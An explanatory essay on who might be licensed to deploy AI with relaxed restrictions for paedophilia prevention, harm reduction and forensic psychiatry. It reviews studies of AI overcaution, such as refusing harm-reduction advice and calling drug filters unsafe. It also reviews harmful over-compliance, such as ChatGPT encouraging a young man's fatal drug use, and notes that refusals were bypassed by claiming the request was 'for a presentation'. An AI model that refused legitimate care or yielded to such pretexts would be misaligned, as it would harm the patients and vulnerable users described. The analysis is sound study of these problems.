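# Who should be licensed to deploy AI for stigmatised clinical interventions

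## Which treatments are meant and why AI models restrict them

A *stigmatised clinical intervention* is treatment or prevention for a condition or behaviour that attracts such condemnation that people hide it and many services avoid it. The examples here come from prevention work with adults who are sexually attracted to children, care for people who use illegal drugs, and forensic psychiatry, which treats mentally ill people who have committed serious offences. All of this work depends on frank talk about subjects that general-purpose AI models often decline to discuss in depth. A clinic that wants to use an AI model in these conversations, for instance to support patients between sessions, needs a model with looser restrictions than the public gets, and somebody has to decide which clinics may have one.

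Such a service usually involves two organisations. The *developer* trains the model and sets its basic restrictions. The *deployer*, such as a hospital, charity or start-up, builds a service on the model and offers it to patients or the public. A *default restriction* is a limit on the model's answers that applies unless the developer or deployer changes it. A *fixed prohibition* is a limit that no deployer, licence or clinical purpose can lift. The clearest example is the ban on sexual material involving children, which none of the treatments described below requires. A *licence* is a conditional, revocable permission, whoever grants it, to deploy AI with relaxed default restrictions for a stated clinical purpose.

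### Three patients

The following patients are composites.

A man tells a therapist that he is sexually attracted to young children and is afraid he will act on it. The therapist asks whether he has already offended, in person or online, when his control feels weakest, and whether he is depressed or suicidal. Clinicians diagnose a disorder only when the attraction has led to offending or causes marked distress or trouble with other people. There is little evidence that therapy can redirect the attraction towards adults, so treatment focuses on behaviour and distress. *Media Coverage of Pedophilia and Its Impact on Help-Seeking Persons with Pedophilia* (Stelzmann, Jahnke and Kuhle, 2022) describes the German prevention network Kein Täter werden ("Don't offend"), where therapists use cognitive behavioural methods to strengthen sexual self-control, emotional regulation and empathy for victims.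 Up to 90% of patients at the Berlin site had committed a sexual offence before therapy, mostly by using abuse images, so the therapist cannot assume that the man has never offended. An AI model that receives the same opening message may refuse, offer only a helpline number, or flag the conversation for a human reviewer, because the message mentions children, sex and a possible future crime together.

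A woman who injects heroin most days visits a syringe service, which supplies sterile equipment, and says she is not ready to stop. The clinician practises *harm reduction*, care that lowers the damage from a behaviour without requiring the person to stop. He asks how she uses and whether she uses alone. He checks that she carries naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, and mentions buprenorphine, which reduces cravings and overdoses, in case she wants it. Campbell, Riback and colleagues (2026), in *Does perceived stigma impact opioid use disorder treatment uptake?*, studied services of this kind in New York, where "low-threshold" treatment accepts goals such as using less. An AI model trained not to assist drug use may treat advice on safer use as assistance and refuse to give it.

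A man with psychosis, detained in a secure hospital after a serious assault, tells a psychologist that he keeps picturing an attack on another patient. The psychologist asks for more detail. *Psychological framework to understand interpersonal violence by forensic patients with psychosis* (Lambe, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) shows what such questioning is like, though it was research and not therapy. A clinical psychologist interviewed 20 patients in England. She explained the limits of confidentiality, then asked each man what he had thought and felt before, during and after particular incidents. She also asked about "near misses", urges he had not acted on, because these reveal what holds a person back.

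Violent thoughts are common. *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation*, a paper on a questionnaire about violent thoughts, cites an early study in which 68% of American undergraduates admitted to ever having had a homicidal thought, and it distinguishes such thoughts from threats and plans. A psychologist has to judge whether a patient's fantasy is turning into a plan. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Assessing and managing risk of patients causing harm* tells British psychiatrists that they can assess and manage this risk but cannot eliminate it. An AI model given a description of violence against an identifiable person may end the conversation or raise an alarm. In a hospital the alarm might be right, but ending the conversation loses information the psychologist needs.

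### How a model comes to refuse

*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who use AI for mental health support, points out that developers deliberately design these refusals as safety measures.

Some safety systems sort content by topic. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, takes this approach. Its drug rule allows general information about a substance and its effects but forbids encouraging or assisting its use. Its self-harm rules forbid giving a person who expresses a wish to hurt themselves any advice beyond appropriate health resources, and they list confessions of self-harm among the content that should not appear at all. Read literally, the drug rule lets a model explain what heroin does, but the syringe-service conversation is forbidden or, at best, borderline.

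Other restrictions come from training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used to train its models to comply if a request looked innocent and refuse if it looked malicious. This approach proved brittle. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a request for technical information about igniting a pyrotechnic material when it was phrased like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for identical information.

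For GPT-5 the company moved to a method that judges the answer more than the question. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general and non-operational, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the later stage of training, each answer to a safety-related request receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is their product:

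*r* = *h* × *s*

The safety score measures compliance with a written policy for the topic. Suppose the policy rates a frank, useful answer about safer drug use at *s* = 0.3. Its reward cannot exceed 0.3, however good the advice. A bland referral with *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.5 earns 0.5, so the model learns to give the referral. (The numbers are invented, but the method does calculate rewards this way.) A clinic that wants the frank answer therefore needs different rules about what counts as safe, because better prompting may not be enough.

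Yuan and colleagues report that the new method made models both safer on ambiguous requests and more helpful, which should benefit the woman at the syringe service. It helps the two men less. In August 2025, OpenAI's policy on illegal wrongdoing required the model to disengage politely whenever a user expressed a clear intent to do harm, even if the requested information would otherwise be allowed. This rule is sensible when a stranger announces a bombing. Fearing an urge is different from intending to act on it, and a capable model may well distinguish the two. But in prevention work and forensic psychiatry, the harmful urge is the reason for the appointment, and patients do not always describe it carefully.

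### Stigma and the decision to seek help

The usual account holds that stigma keeps people away from treatment. The evidence is messier than that.

Stelzmann and colleagues held four focus groups in Berlin in 2018 with 20 patients of the German prevention network. Some had put off treatment because they expected to share a room with the "monsters" they knew from the news. Others came because factual news reports about the programme, especially interviews with patients, had persuaded them to trust it. One man said he avoided even searching for the subject online because the search engine would log his query and address. All the participants had already reached treatment, so the study excludes people whom stigma kept away for good. The patients' own therapists led the discussions, which may have influenced what they said.

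A larger survey by Jahnke, McPhail and colleagues (2024), *Stigma processes, psychological distress, and attitudes toward seeking treatment among pedohebephilic people*, helps to separate the kinds of stigma. They questioned 283 people, recruited through online forums, who were attracted to prepubescent or early pubescent children.

| What respondents reported | Correlation with a positive attitude to seeking treatment |
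|---|---|
| Expecting a therapist to react badly to disclosure | −0.27 |
| Expecting rejection from people in general | −0.02 (no detectable link) |
| Having taken society's contempt to heart | +0.26 |
| Knowing more about psychotherapy | +0.30 |

The correlations are modest, and a survey taken at one moment cannot establish cause. The survey also measured attitudes, not whether people later booked an appointment. Still, general hostility made no detectable difference, and people who felt more shame were more likely to want help. People were deterred by the reaction they expected from the particular person they would have to tell.

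That expectation has some basis. *Primary Health Professionals' Beliefs, Experiences, and Willingness to Treat Minor-Attracted Persons* reviews research in which people avoided seeking help for fear that a professional would report them for the attraction alone, and other research in which some professionals were willing to do so. In *Clinician Stigma and Willingness to Treat Those With Sexual Interest in Children*, Roche and Stephens (2022) gave 101 North American clinicians a fictional referral and found that those with less stigmatising attitudes were more likely to accept the client. Not everyone in the field concludes that stigma should be reduced. *A Review of Academic Use of the Term "Minor Attracted Persons"* criticises that assumption and cites the view that stigma can push people towards help, which fits the result on shame.

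Research on addiction is similarly divided. Luderer, Stockreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Stigma from healthcare professionals and care-limiting behaviors*, surveyed 119 addiction inpatients in Frankfurt. Because they feared worse treatment from medical staff, 49.6% had concealed their substance use, 36.1% were reluctant to seek care when ill and 29.4% had broken off a treatment. Most of these patients had alcohol problems and fewer than one in ten had an opioid use disorder, so the figures apply only loosely to the woman at the syringe service. In the New York study, which is closer to her situation, Campbell and colleagues followed 97 syringe-service clients and found no link between stigma scores and having a buprenorphine prescription a month later. Clients whom a provider had once denied care were, if anything, more likely to have one. But every participant had joined a treatment trial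 and said they wanted the medicine, so, as in Berlin, the sample probably excluded the people whom stigma deters most.

Patients in secure hospitals are already in treatment, but stigma and fear delay disclosure. Swiss staff interviewed for *The perspective of staff members of two forensic psychiatric clinics* knew that patients kept their thoughts to themselves in case someone later used those thoughts against them. Patients have reason to be cautious, because what a patient tells one trusted nurse goes into notes and reports for the wider team without his consent, as *On Being Open in Closed Places* observes.

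If the reaction people expect from a listener is what matters, an AI model known for refusing or reporting could put off the same people that a hostile therapist does, and a calm one might reach some of them earlier. This is conjecture, because none of these surveys asked about AI. But people can be afraid to ask a machine too, as was the man who would not type his question into a search engine.

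### Four permission levels

Licensing an AI system to explain buprenorphine and licensing one to prescribe it should require different tests. The following scale separates such cases, but it is not a recognised legal or industry standard.

1. **General information.** The model explains what pedophilic disorder is, how naloxone works or what happens in a secure hospital. Default restrictions often allow this already.
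2. **Hearing disclosures without automatic refusal.** The man can say what he is afraid of, and the model stays in the conversation and asks ordinary follow-up questions. It gives no advice tailored to him.
3. **Personalised therapeutic or harm-reduction advice.** The model helps him plan for a situation he finds risky, or helps the woman lower her chance of an overdose given what she actually takes.
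4. **Decisions about medication, treatment or liberty.** The model's output settles, or heavily influences, whether a patient gets a drug, stays in a programme or leaves the hospital. Human clinicians do not always hold this power themselves. For Swedish forensic patients whom assessors judge to pose a continuing risk of serious reoffending, a court decides on leave and discharge, as *Virtual reality-assisted psychological treatment of aggression for violent offenders* explains.

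Level 2 carries some risk, because a model that receives a disclosure creates a record of it, and the deployer may then have a legal duty to act on what the patient said. At level 3, the model can also do harm by giving bad advice.

### The same words from different people

The central difficulty is that a patient seeking help and someone seeking to do harm can send the same message. A man may ask which situations with children are risky so that he can avoid them or seek them out. The model has only his text and cannot check his medical record or call his doctor.

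Researchers who test models face the same problem. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models on benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task, where they should help fully with the benign version and give limited help with the others. Models did better on ambiguous requests when they turned them into a safer task than when they kept the answer general. A good therapist does something similar, and a model could steer the man's question towards keeping his distance from children. But the versions differ in how they present the purpose of the request, and a person with bad intentions can copy the benign one.

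Patients and offenders overlap, so even a more capable model could not sort them into two separate groups. Salter, Whitten and colleagues (2026), in *A Descriptive Study of the Attitudes, Characteristics and Behaviours Differentiating Men*, surveyed 4,918 men in Australia, Britain and the United States and classed 642 of them as having a sexual interest in children. Of these, 43.8% wanted help. The men who wanted help had 2.78 times the odds of having already offended, mainly because of online offences. The definition was broad, and one of its six qualifying questions asked whether the man was worried about sexual feelings towards anyone under 18 and wanted support, so a man could enter the group by asking for help. Even so, a service that refused everyone who had offended would turn away many of the people it is meant to treat.

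A clinic can check some things that a model cannot, because it can meet the patient, take a history, notice when his story changes and call someone when necessary. The basic argument for licensing is that it checks the organisation behind the service instead of the wording of a message. This argument is weaker when the organisation knows no more about the user than the model does, as with an anonymous helpline, but such helplines may be the only services that the most frightened people will use. Any licensing scheme therefore has to decide who may hold a licence, on what evidence, and under what supervision.

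## What refusals and overly permissive answers do to patients

A licence is worthwhile only if default restrictions harm the people who need treatment. A model can err through *over-refusal*, which means declining, deflecting or lecturing when a clinician would have helped, or through *over-compliance*, which means giving help that a competent clinician would withhold. Researchers have found many cases of both, sometimes in the same model, but they have rarely checked what happened to patients afterwards.

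### How refusals feel

*Beyond the Single Turn* reports an August 2025 survey of 53 people in the United States, of whom 32 used AI for mental health support and 21 were professionals, such as therapists and psychiatrists. Thirteen of the users had experienced a refusal. Both groups read descriptions of refusals, based on news stories and Reddit posts, and rated the psychological effect on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with a midpoint of 4. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Across both groups, the average rating was higher for the long-term effect (4.07) than for the effect in the first few hours (3.49). These averages are close to neutral, even though the online stories leaned towards bad experiences. However, the sample is small and individual ratings varied a lot.

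Interviews with six users and ten professionals brought out stronger feelings. When one man mentioned that alcohol tired him more as he aged, the model told him to see a doctor. He stopped feeling safe and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had given. A woman said her first refusal made her feel ashamed. She came to prefer blunt refusals to soft ones, which change the subject in a friendly voice, because she could at least recognise a blunt one. Her preference raises a problem for OpenAI's move from blunt refusals to safe-completions. But another user, who had been angry when ChatGPT told him to get help, later decided it had been right. The professionals generally favoured referral to a human in a crisis, though one thought that a bare helpline number could feel like being hung up on.

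The same study describes a case in which a model declined to tell a user where to find methamphetamine. A clinician who reviewed the case understood why, but said she would have asked what the person wanted from the drug. She suggested that a landlord might have offered to waive the rent in exchange for it. Her question reveals nothing dangerous, so a model could ask it without special permission.

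The researchers recorded perceptions only. They did not track symptoms, self-harm or whether anyone went on to see a clinician.

Ni and Yang (2025) argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that abrupt refusal is itself harmful. In their account, a distressed person confides in a chatbot and comes to trust it, but then a safety rule is triggered and the chatbot's tone changes without warning. The person takes this as rejection, feels ashamed and becomes less willing to seek help from anyone. Ni and Yang compare this to a therapist ending treatment without notice, which the profession regards as abandonment. They propose that the model instead acknowledge the distress, explain its limits plainly and offer a choice of next steps.

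The argument is plausible, but Ni and Yang present it as a viewpoint and the remedy as an untested hypothesis. Their evidence is user reports, including one anonymised social media post. The weakest step is the last, that a single rebuff leads to lasting avoidance of help. Jahnke and colleagues linked reluctance to seek help to the reaction people expected from a therapist, not to general hostility. A rebuff from a machine could resemble either.

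### Teaching a model to refuse kindly

Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tried to write better refusals in *PSYCHOSAFE*. They paired prompts from public safety tests with supportive replies, producing 8,019 pairs across five domains: suicide and self-harm (2,578), substance use (1,998), weapons (1,740), violence (1,377) and sexual crimes (326). The pairs use only 14 different replies, all handwritten. Each reply declines gently, suggests a coping step, points to outside help and closes warmly.

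The team then gave Qwen 3.5 27B, a freely available model, a long instruction to answer in this way. A larger model scored Qwen's answers to 500 new prompts on four criteria: whether it refused, whether it used a recognised psychological technique, whether it referred the person elsewhere and whether the answer was relevant. The average score rose from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100. Two human raters scored 50 of the answers and agreed moderately well with the larger model.

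That improvement would not necessarily help the woman at the syringe service. Answers earn marks for refusing, so a frank and useful reply about safer drug use would lose marks. The team also tested the model on 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous. With the new instruction, it refused 24.0% of them, up from 13.2%. Retraining the model on the 8,019 pairs cut refusals of the harmless prompts to 3.6%, but it also cut refusals of 200 similar-looking unsafe prompts from 59.0% to 17.0%. The retrained model also mistook some victims and witnesses for perpetrators.

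So neither version got better at telling the two kinds of request apart, which is the skill patients need. Barmina and colleagues did not measure effects on people, which they say would take a separate study with safeguards for participants.

### Questions from people who use drugs

Refusal does not seem to be the main obstacle to harm reduction, since models mostly answered these questions, at least in the largest test. *HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) put 2,160 questions to 11 models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Llama 3.3 and two medical models. Ten of the eleven gave a usable answer at least 95% of the time. The exception, Google's Gemma 3, mostly returned blanks when a question called for a number. The models had to answer in a fixed format, such as "yes" or "no" plus a reason, which probably left less room for refusal than an ordinary chat.

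Accuracy was the bigger problem. On 1,638 questions about whether something was safe, such as driving after taking a particular drug, the models scored between 59.0% and 88.8%. They erred mostly towards caution. GPT-4.1's yes answers were nearly always right, but it answered yes to only 78.0% of the questions where yes was correct. One of the medical models answered no to almost every question. Accuracy was often below 60% on questions about doses, timings and other quantities.

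Some mistakes understated the danger. Wang and colleagues' reference source rates combining opioids and ketamine as dangerous, because an unconscious person may choke on vomit. The o4-mini model rated it low risk under medical supervision.

Giving the models trusted harm-reduction material raised most of their scores on the safety questions, including o3-mini's, which rose from 87.7% to 95.0%. It also removed the most severe underestimates of risky combinations, although milder ones became more common. One weakness is that an AI model extracted most of the answer key from the source material. The result still matters for licensing, because lifting restrictions from a model that gets doses wrong makes it more dangerous.

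Refusal was much more visible in a smaller Australian test. In *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots 12 questions about wheel filters, small devices that remove particles and bacteria from a drug before injection. They used new accounts with default settings in July 2025 and marked the answers out of 60 against guidance from harm-reduction services. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87%, ChatGPT-4o 77%, a version of DeepSeek R1 22% and Llama 4 18%. The DeepSeek and Llama models both refused to answer the basic question of how to use a filter.

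DeepSeek went further and described filters as unsafe and "highly discouraged". A person who believed that might inject without a filter, so DeepSeek's excessive caution became harmful misinformation. ChatGPT also made an error, recommending a syringe too small for many dissolved tablets. The test was limited because the two markers knew which model they were marking and nobody asked follow-up questions. But it shows two general-purpose chatbots giving detailed harm-reduction advice to anonymous members of the public without a licence.

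It is unknown whether such advice prevents infections or overdoses. The review *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* reports that its authors know of no study evaluating language models as dedicated harm-reduction tools in addiction care.

### The untested disclosure

There is even less evidence about the man who fears acting on his attraction to children. There seems to be no published test of how AI models respond to someone who discloses such an attraction and asks for help. The sexual-crime prompts in PSYCHOSAFE come from collections of harmful requests and concern topics such as grooming and assault, so they differ from this kind of request for help.

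The closest study may be Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, which compared six models on 180 high-risk disclosures, including threats of violence and child endangerment. Four licensed clinicians devised the scoring, which rewarded acknowledging the risk, showing empathy, encouraging the person to seek help, giving specific resources and inviting them to keep talking. These criteria are reasonable for the man too, but he is not in crisis, and a model could meet all five without establishing whether he has already offended.

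People do seek help with stigmatised behaviour by typing to strangers. *First Evaluation of a Novel Live-Chat Service for Preventing Child Sexual Abuse* (Gregg, Kalebic and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat line with human responders. In its first three months, 104 people used it, and more than half wanted help with their own behaviour. Chat users were younger than the people who telephoned.

The belief that AI models fail this group therefore rests on developers' written policies and on how models handle other taboo subjects. It may well be correct, and clinicians could easily check it by writing a few hundred disclosures, some from men who have offended and some from men who haven't, and grading the replies. Anyone seeking a licence in this field should do this first.

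### When models help too readily

For *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, created ChatGPT accounts for three imaginary 13-year-olds. One was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight and one wanted to impress his friends with drink and drugs. CCDH wrote 20 prompts for each child, then ran all 60 prompts 20 times through the developer interface. It judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful, and almost half of the harmful ones included suggestions for continuing. When ChatGPT refused a request, the researchers could often get an answer by saying it was "for a presentation" or for a friend.

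CCDH chose the prompts and decided what counted as harm, so its 53% figure is not the chance that a teenager's conversation goes wrong. It also tested through the developer interface, which bypasses any protections a company can add to its consumer app. The ease of getting round refusals is more informative, because it shows how unreliable an unverified statement of purpose is.

These results describe ChatGPT in mid-2025. Futurism reported that in a retest that autumn, GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts, compared with 52 for the older GPT-4o. According to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, the prompts again covered self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse.

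OpenAI revised the model soon afterwards and compared its versions of 15 August and 3 October 2025 on prompts designed to trick the model. The share of acceptable answers rose from 92.6% to 95.7% on non-violent crime and from 94.2% to 96.8% on violence. OpenAI used its own prompts and graders, so these figures cannot settle the dispute with CCDH. There seems to be no independent repeat of the CCDH test on models released in 2026.

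Other research suggests that the type of product matters. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes an October 2025 study by the paediatrician Ryan Brewster and colleagues. They posed as teenagers dealing with self-harm, sexual assault or a substance use disorder in 75 conversations with 25 popular chatbots, one per chatbot for each story. General-purpose models failed to suggest a helpline or similar resource in about a quarter of conversations. Companion chatbots, which play a character, did worse on all five measures, including empathy and recognising when to involve a professional, and one told a suicidal teenager to go ahead. The researchers did not compare the chatbots with clinicians, and one conversation per story is weak evidence about any single product.

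A model can answer dangerous questions and still withhold help from patients who need it, as a study led by Ryan McBain of the research institute RAND found. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports that the team wrote 30 questions about suicide, graded them by risk and put each one to three models 100 times in October 2024. None of the models directly answered questions in the highest-risk group. But ChatGPT, running the small GPT-4o mini model, gave direct answers to 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones. It also tended to avoid questions about getting help, such as where to find good online resources for suicidal thoughts. Loosening this model across the board would have made its dangerous answers worse, and tightening it would have blocked even more people looking for help. Fox 29's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle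 suicide-related questions* adds that the team did not judge the quality of the answers or test longer conversations.

One of the worst known cases developed over longer conversations. Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* recounts the death of Sam Nelson, a Californian who at 18 asked ChatGPT how much kratom, a plant-based drug, he could take without overdosing. ChatGPT refused to answer and suggested a health professional. He kept coming back over the next 18 months, and according to chat logs his mother shared with the news site SFGate, ChatGPT began to give him dosing advice and then encouragement. In May 2025 he told his mother about his drug use and went to a clinic, where they agreed on a treatment plan. She found him dead the next day. He had taken alcohol, Xanax and kratom, a combination he had discussed with ChatGPT hours earlier. We cannot tell from one case how often this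 happens, or what he would have done without the chatbot. But ChatGPT made both errors with him, first refusing when he asked how to avoid an overdose and later encouraging him when he needed someone to stop him.

The patient in the secure hospital faces a related risk. A 2026 study in *JAMA Psychiatry* found that popular chatbots tend to give inappropriate or unhelpful replies to messages that show signs of psychosis (summarised in Dolan, 2026, *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*). A model that goes along with a delusion could do him more harm than one that refuses to talk.

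### Would better defaults make licences unnecessary?

This evidence could be read as a reason to simply improve the model everybody gets. Many user complaints concern the model's manner, including unexplained refusals, misread intentions and useless referrals. Better wording and a clarifying question would address these without unlocking dangerous content. Developers can also change a default within weeks, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, and the change reaches people who would never approach a clinic. Guidance for health models is already moving this way. *ClinAlign* (2026), a project that trains such models on clinicians' preferences, calls for harm-reduction counselling that covers withdrawal, relapse and the warning signs of overdose.

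Under the same guidance, models should avoid "actionable details that facilitate misuse", which makes better defaults hard to set. Choo and colleagues gave marks for complete instructions on filtering a drug for injection. CCDH would surely have called that answer harmful if one of its fictional 13-year-olds had received it. No single default can do well on both tests unless the system knows who is asking. A reliable age check would solve part of this problem more cheaply than a licensing scheme, but it would not distinguish an adult who wants to avoid children from one who wants to get near them.

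One argument for giving frank models only to vetted services is that a clinic can check who its patients are and watch how conversations develop over months. A clinician reading Sam Nelson's chats might have noticed the change in his questions. Services can also limit what a chatbot does. Drugbot, a harm-reduction chatbot from the British charity Cranstoun and the company Substancy, avoids questions about buying or making drugs and directs users to human help when it detects signs of overdose risk, according to Filter. Its makers admitted only professionals at first and opened it to the public in December 2023.

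Vetting a service does not make its model's facts correct, and nobody has shown that patients of a vetted service do better. Vetting also leaves out people who turn to a general chatbot because they distrust professional care or cannot reach it, as several users in *Beyond the Single Turn* did. Those people would be worse off if developers left difficult conversations to licensed clinics and did not improve how the public model handles them.

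Few of these studies followed any patients, so it is reasonable to be cautious and do neither until somebody has measured outcomes. But the existing refusals are also untested, and they operate on a very large scale. Ni and Yang cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, which at 700 million users is about a million people a week. Trials of therapy chatbots and tests with simulated patients can supply some of the missing evidence, but the rest can come only from real services allowed to operate under close observation. Waiting makes sense for decisions about medication or liberty, but a strict rule of waiting before allowing frank conversation would prevent anyone from collecting that evidence.

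On balance, better defaults should come first, and they would remove a good part of the need for licences. For the three patients, the division might look like this:

| Patient | What a better default could do for anyone | What would still need a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Man afraid of acting on his attraction | Treat a feared urge as different from an intention, stay calm, name a confidential service | Ask about past offences and help him plan for situations he finds risky |
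| Woman who injects heroin | Explain naloxone and sterile equipment accurately, find a nearby service | Tailor advice over time to what she takes and to her medical history |
| Man with violent fantasies | Ask whether anyone is in danger now, without ending the conversation | Explore the fantasy in detail, with staff on hand who can act on it |

The boundary between the last two columns will move as default models improve. In July 2025 a clinic using Llama 4 would have needed special permission to explain a wheel filter, while one using Gemini would not. Licence applicants should therefore have to show that the current unlicensed model fails on the kinds of questions their patients ask before anyone considers relaxing the restrictions.

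## How AI developers lift restrictions now, and what they never lift

If a clinic can show that the public model fails its patients, it can currently ask only the developer for a different one. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both loosen restrictions for selected customers. Their procedures are similar and focus on cybersecurity and biology.

### From the usage policy to an adjusted model

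The clinic's first restrictions come from Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds everyone who sends text to Claude, including patients who use a service built on it. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by the policy tracker ConductAtlas. The policy prohibits some uses for all customers and adds requirements for high-risk uses, such as medical advice, and for certain products, such as public chatbots.

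It does not bar therapy or harm reduction as such. The drug clause covers illegal production, acquisition, sale and distribution, and does not mention taking drugs. The ban on sexually explicit material, which applies to every customer, could cause trouble because it includes "content related to sexual fetishes or fantasies". Read literally, this covers a therapist's ordinary question about a patient's fantasies. Anthropic probably means only explicit material, but a prevention service would want written confirmation before opening.

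The clinic then writes instructions that the model receives before each conversation, for instance that the users inject drugs and want frank answers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rulebook for its models, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the deployer's instructions (OpenAI calls deployers "developers"), then the user's, and last the default behaviours that context alone can change. In one example, a deployer tells the model that it can print any book in full, but the model declines a user's request for a complete text because OpenAI's rule on copyright outranks the deployer's instruction. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the top tier as a relatively small set of rules that neither users nor deployers can override.

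How much a clinic's instructions can change therefore depends on the tier in which OpenAI has placed the relevant rule. The October 2025 version of the rulebook puts the rule on drug advice in the top tier (OpenAI, 2025). Under this rule, the model must not give detailed, actionable steps for illicit or harmful activities. It can offer neutral facts and translate or summarise text that the user supplies, but no other context counts as an exception. Instructions for filtering a drug before injection seem to break the rule as written, although ChatGPT-4o had given them to Choo and colleagues in July 2025.

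Deployers cannot override the rule on gore and depictions of illegal sexual activity either, but it has exceptions for scientific, medical and similar contexts. These exceptions should help a psychologist who wants to discuss a patient's assault. OpenAI updated the rulebook on 18 August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not mention any of these rules among the changes.

OpenAI accepts some risk of misuse. It wants its models to refuse to explain how to get away with shoplifting but to tell a shopkeeper how to prevent it, even though a thief could ask the same question. A man who wants help keeping away from children is similarly asking how to prevent harm, even though someone else could misuse the answer.

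Separate software also checks conversations as they happen and can block an answer. Anthropic notes that a block does not necessarily mean the customer has broken the policy. Because these safeguards sit outside the model, the company can adjust them for one customer without retraining it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is only for vetted customers, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic has also made the public safeguards more precise, and its biology filter now interrupts harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often than the version that launched with the earlier Fable 5. Everyone received this improvement, including clinics, without having to apply.

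A customer whose legitimate work is still blocked can apply to an *access programme*, which gives vetted customers a model with adjusted restrictions. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. Members of the life-sciences programme get safeguards suited to professional research, while all other safeguards stay on. In a 2025 account of its vetting, Anthropic said its staff manually checked whether an organisation was legitimate, followed company policy and kept information secure.

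OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their governance, their biosafety and security controls, and their intended use of the model. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on subjects with both beneficial and harmful uses, but the model still blocks anything associated with weapons. Neither company mentions asking for evidence that the intended use works. That is reasonable for research, which is done to find out whether something works, but it would be a serious omission for treatment.

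Developers can also grant access in tiers. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes two tiers for approved cybersecurity workers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and advises starting with Blue for most defensive work. A therapy programme could similarly use the four permission levels to grade access.

Both companies monitor customers after approval. OpenAI says it will monitor closely for abuse, and Anthropic can warn, limit, suspend or cut off a customer. This is awkward for a clinic because monitoring requires data. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the application form for its cyber programme, excluded organisations whose contracts prevented Anthropic from retaining their data. A service that hears disclosures about sexual attraction to children would want such a contract. Anthropic has since begun introducing a system that keeps the data on cloud servers the customer controls and, by default,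 leaves any human review to the customer. A large hospital could manage this more easily than a small charity.

### Is there a programme for therapy?

Neither company seems to advertise a programme for treatment or harm reduction. Anthropic gives its two programmes as examples, so others may exist.

Setting one up might also be harder than copying the existing programmes. Anthropic can turn Fable into Mythos by changing the filters around the model. But many of OpenAI's refusals come from training, as Yuan and colleagues explained, and a developer cannot switch off a trained refusal for one customer as easily as it can change a filter. It might have to train a separate version, or train the model to follow a clinic's instructions on subjects where it now ignores them.

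Public hospitals may have another option, because Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions by contract to the public mission of certain government customers. It is unclear whether a secure hospital would qualify, and Anthropic's policy separately bans using its models for criminal-justice decisions.

According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI's most recent step in child protection was a free tool, released on 16 November 2026, that helps vetted organisations detect abuse images. The company also added warnings and temporary pauses to ChatGPT to interrupt harmful behaviour. A pause may stop a man temporarily, but he will still need somebody to talk to.

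OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* looks closer to what a clinic needs, because it checks professional credentials. Physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States can sign up for free. They need a National Provider Identifier, the number that identifies health professionals, and a licence that an outside company can verify. The service offers searches of medical literature with citations, help with notes and referral letters, and credits towards continuing education. OpenAI does not train its models on what clinicians type, and eligible clinicians can sign the agreement required before entering identifiable patient information.

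OpenAI lists no change in what the model will refuse for verified clinicians, but does not rule one out. Members keep their ordinary ChatGPT workspace, so a verified clinician could check in an afternoon by putting the same 50 questions about safer drug use or violent fantasies to both versions and comparing the answers. Until somebody does, it is safest to assume that verification brings better tools and privacy terms but not franker answers.

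The product would be a poor fit for the three patients in any case. Its list of eligible professions leaves out psychologists and counsellors, who do much of the work in prevention programmes and secure hospitals. The product is also for clinicians' own use, whereas the clinic wants a model that patients can talk to.

A clinic could avoid the developers' procedures by running a freely available model, such as Qwen, on its own computers. No developer would vet the clinic or monitor its conversations. Access programmes therefore control only clinics that want to use the developers' hosted models.

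### A human must read the advice first

Even with a franker model, a clinic that used Claude would have to follow Anthropic's rules on medical advice. Anthropic classes assessing, diagnosing or treating a mental health condition as a high-risk use. A qualified person with the authority to change the AI's recommendations must meaningfully review each one before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. This reviewer needs the training or experience to judge the output, and a professional licence where the law requires one. The clinic must also tell the patient clearly that AI helped produce the advice.

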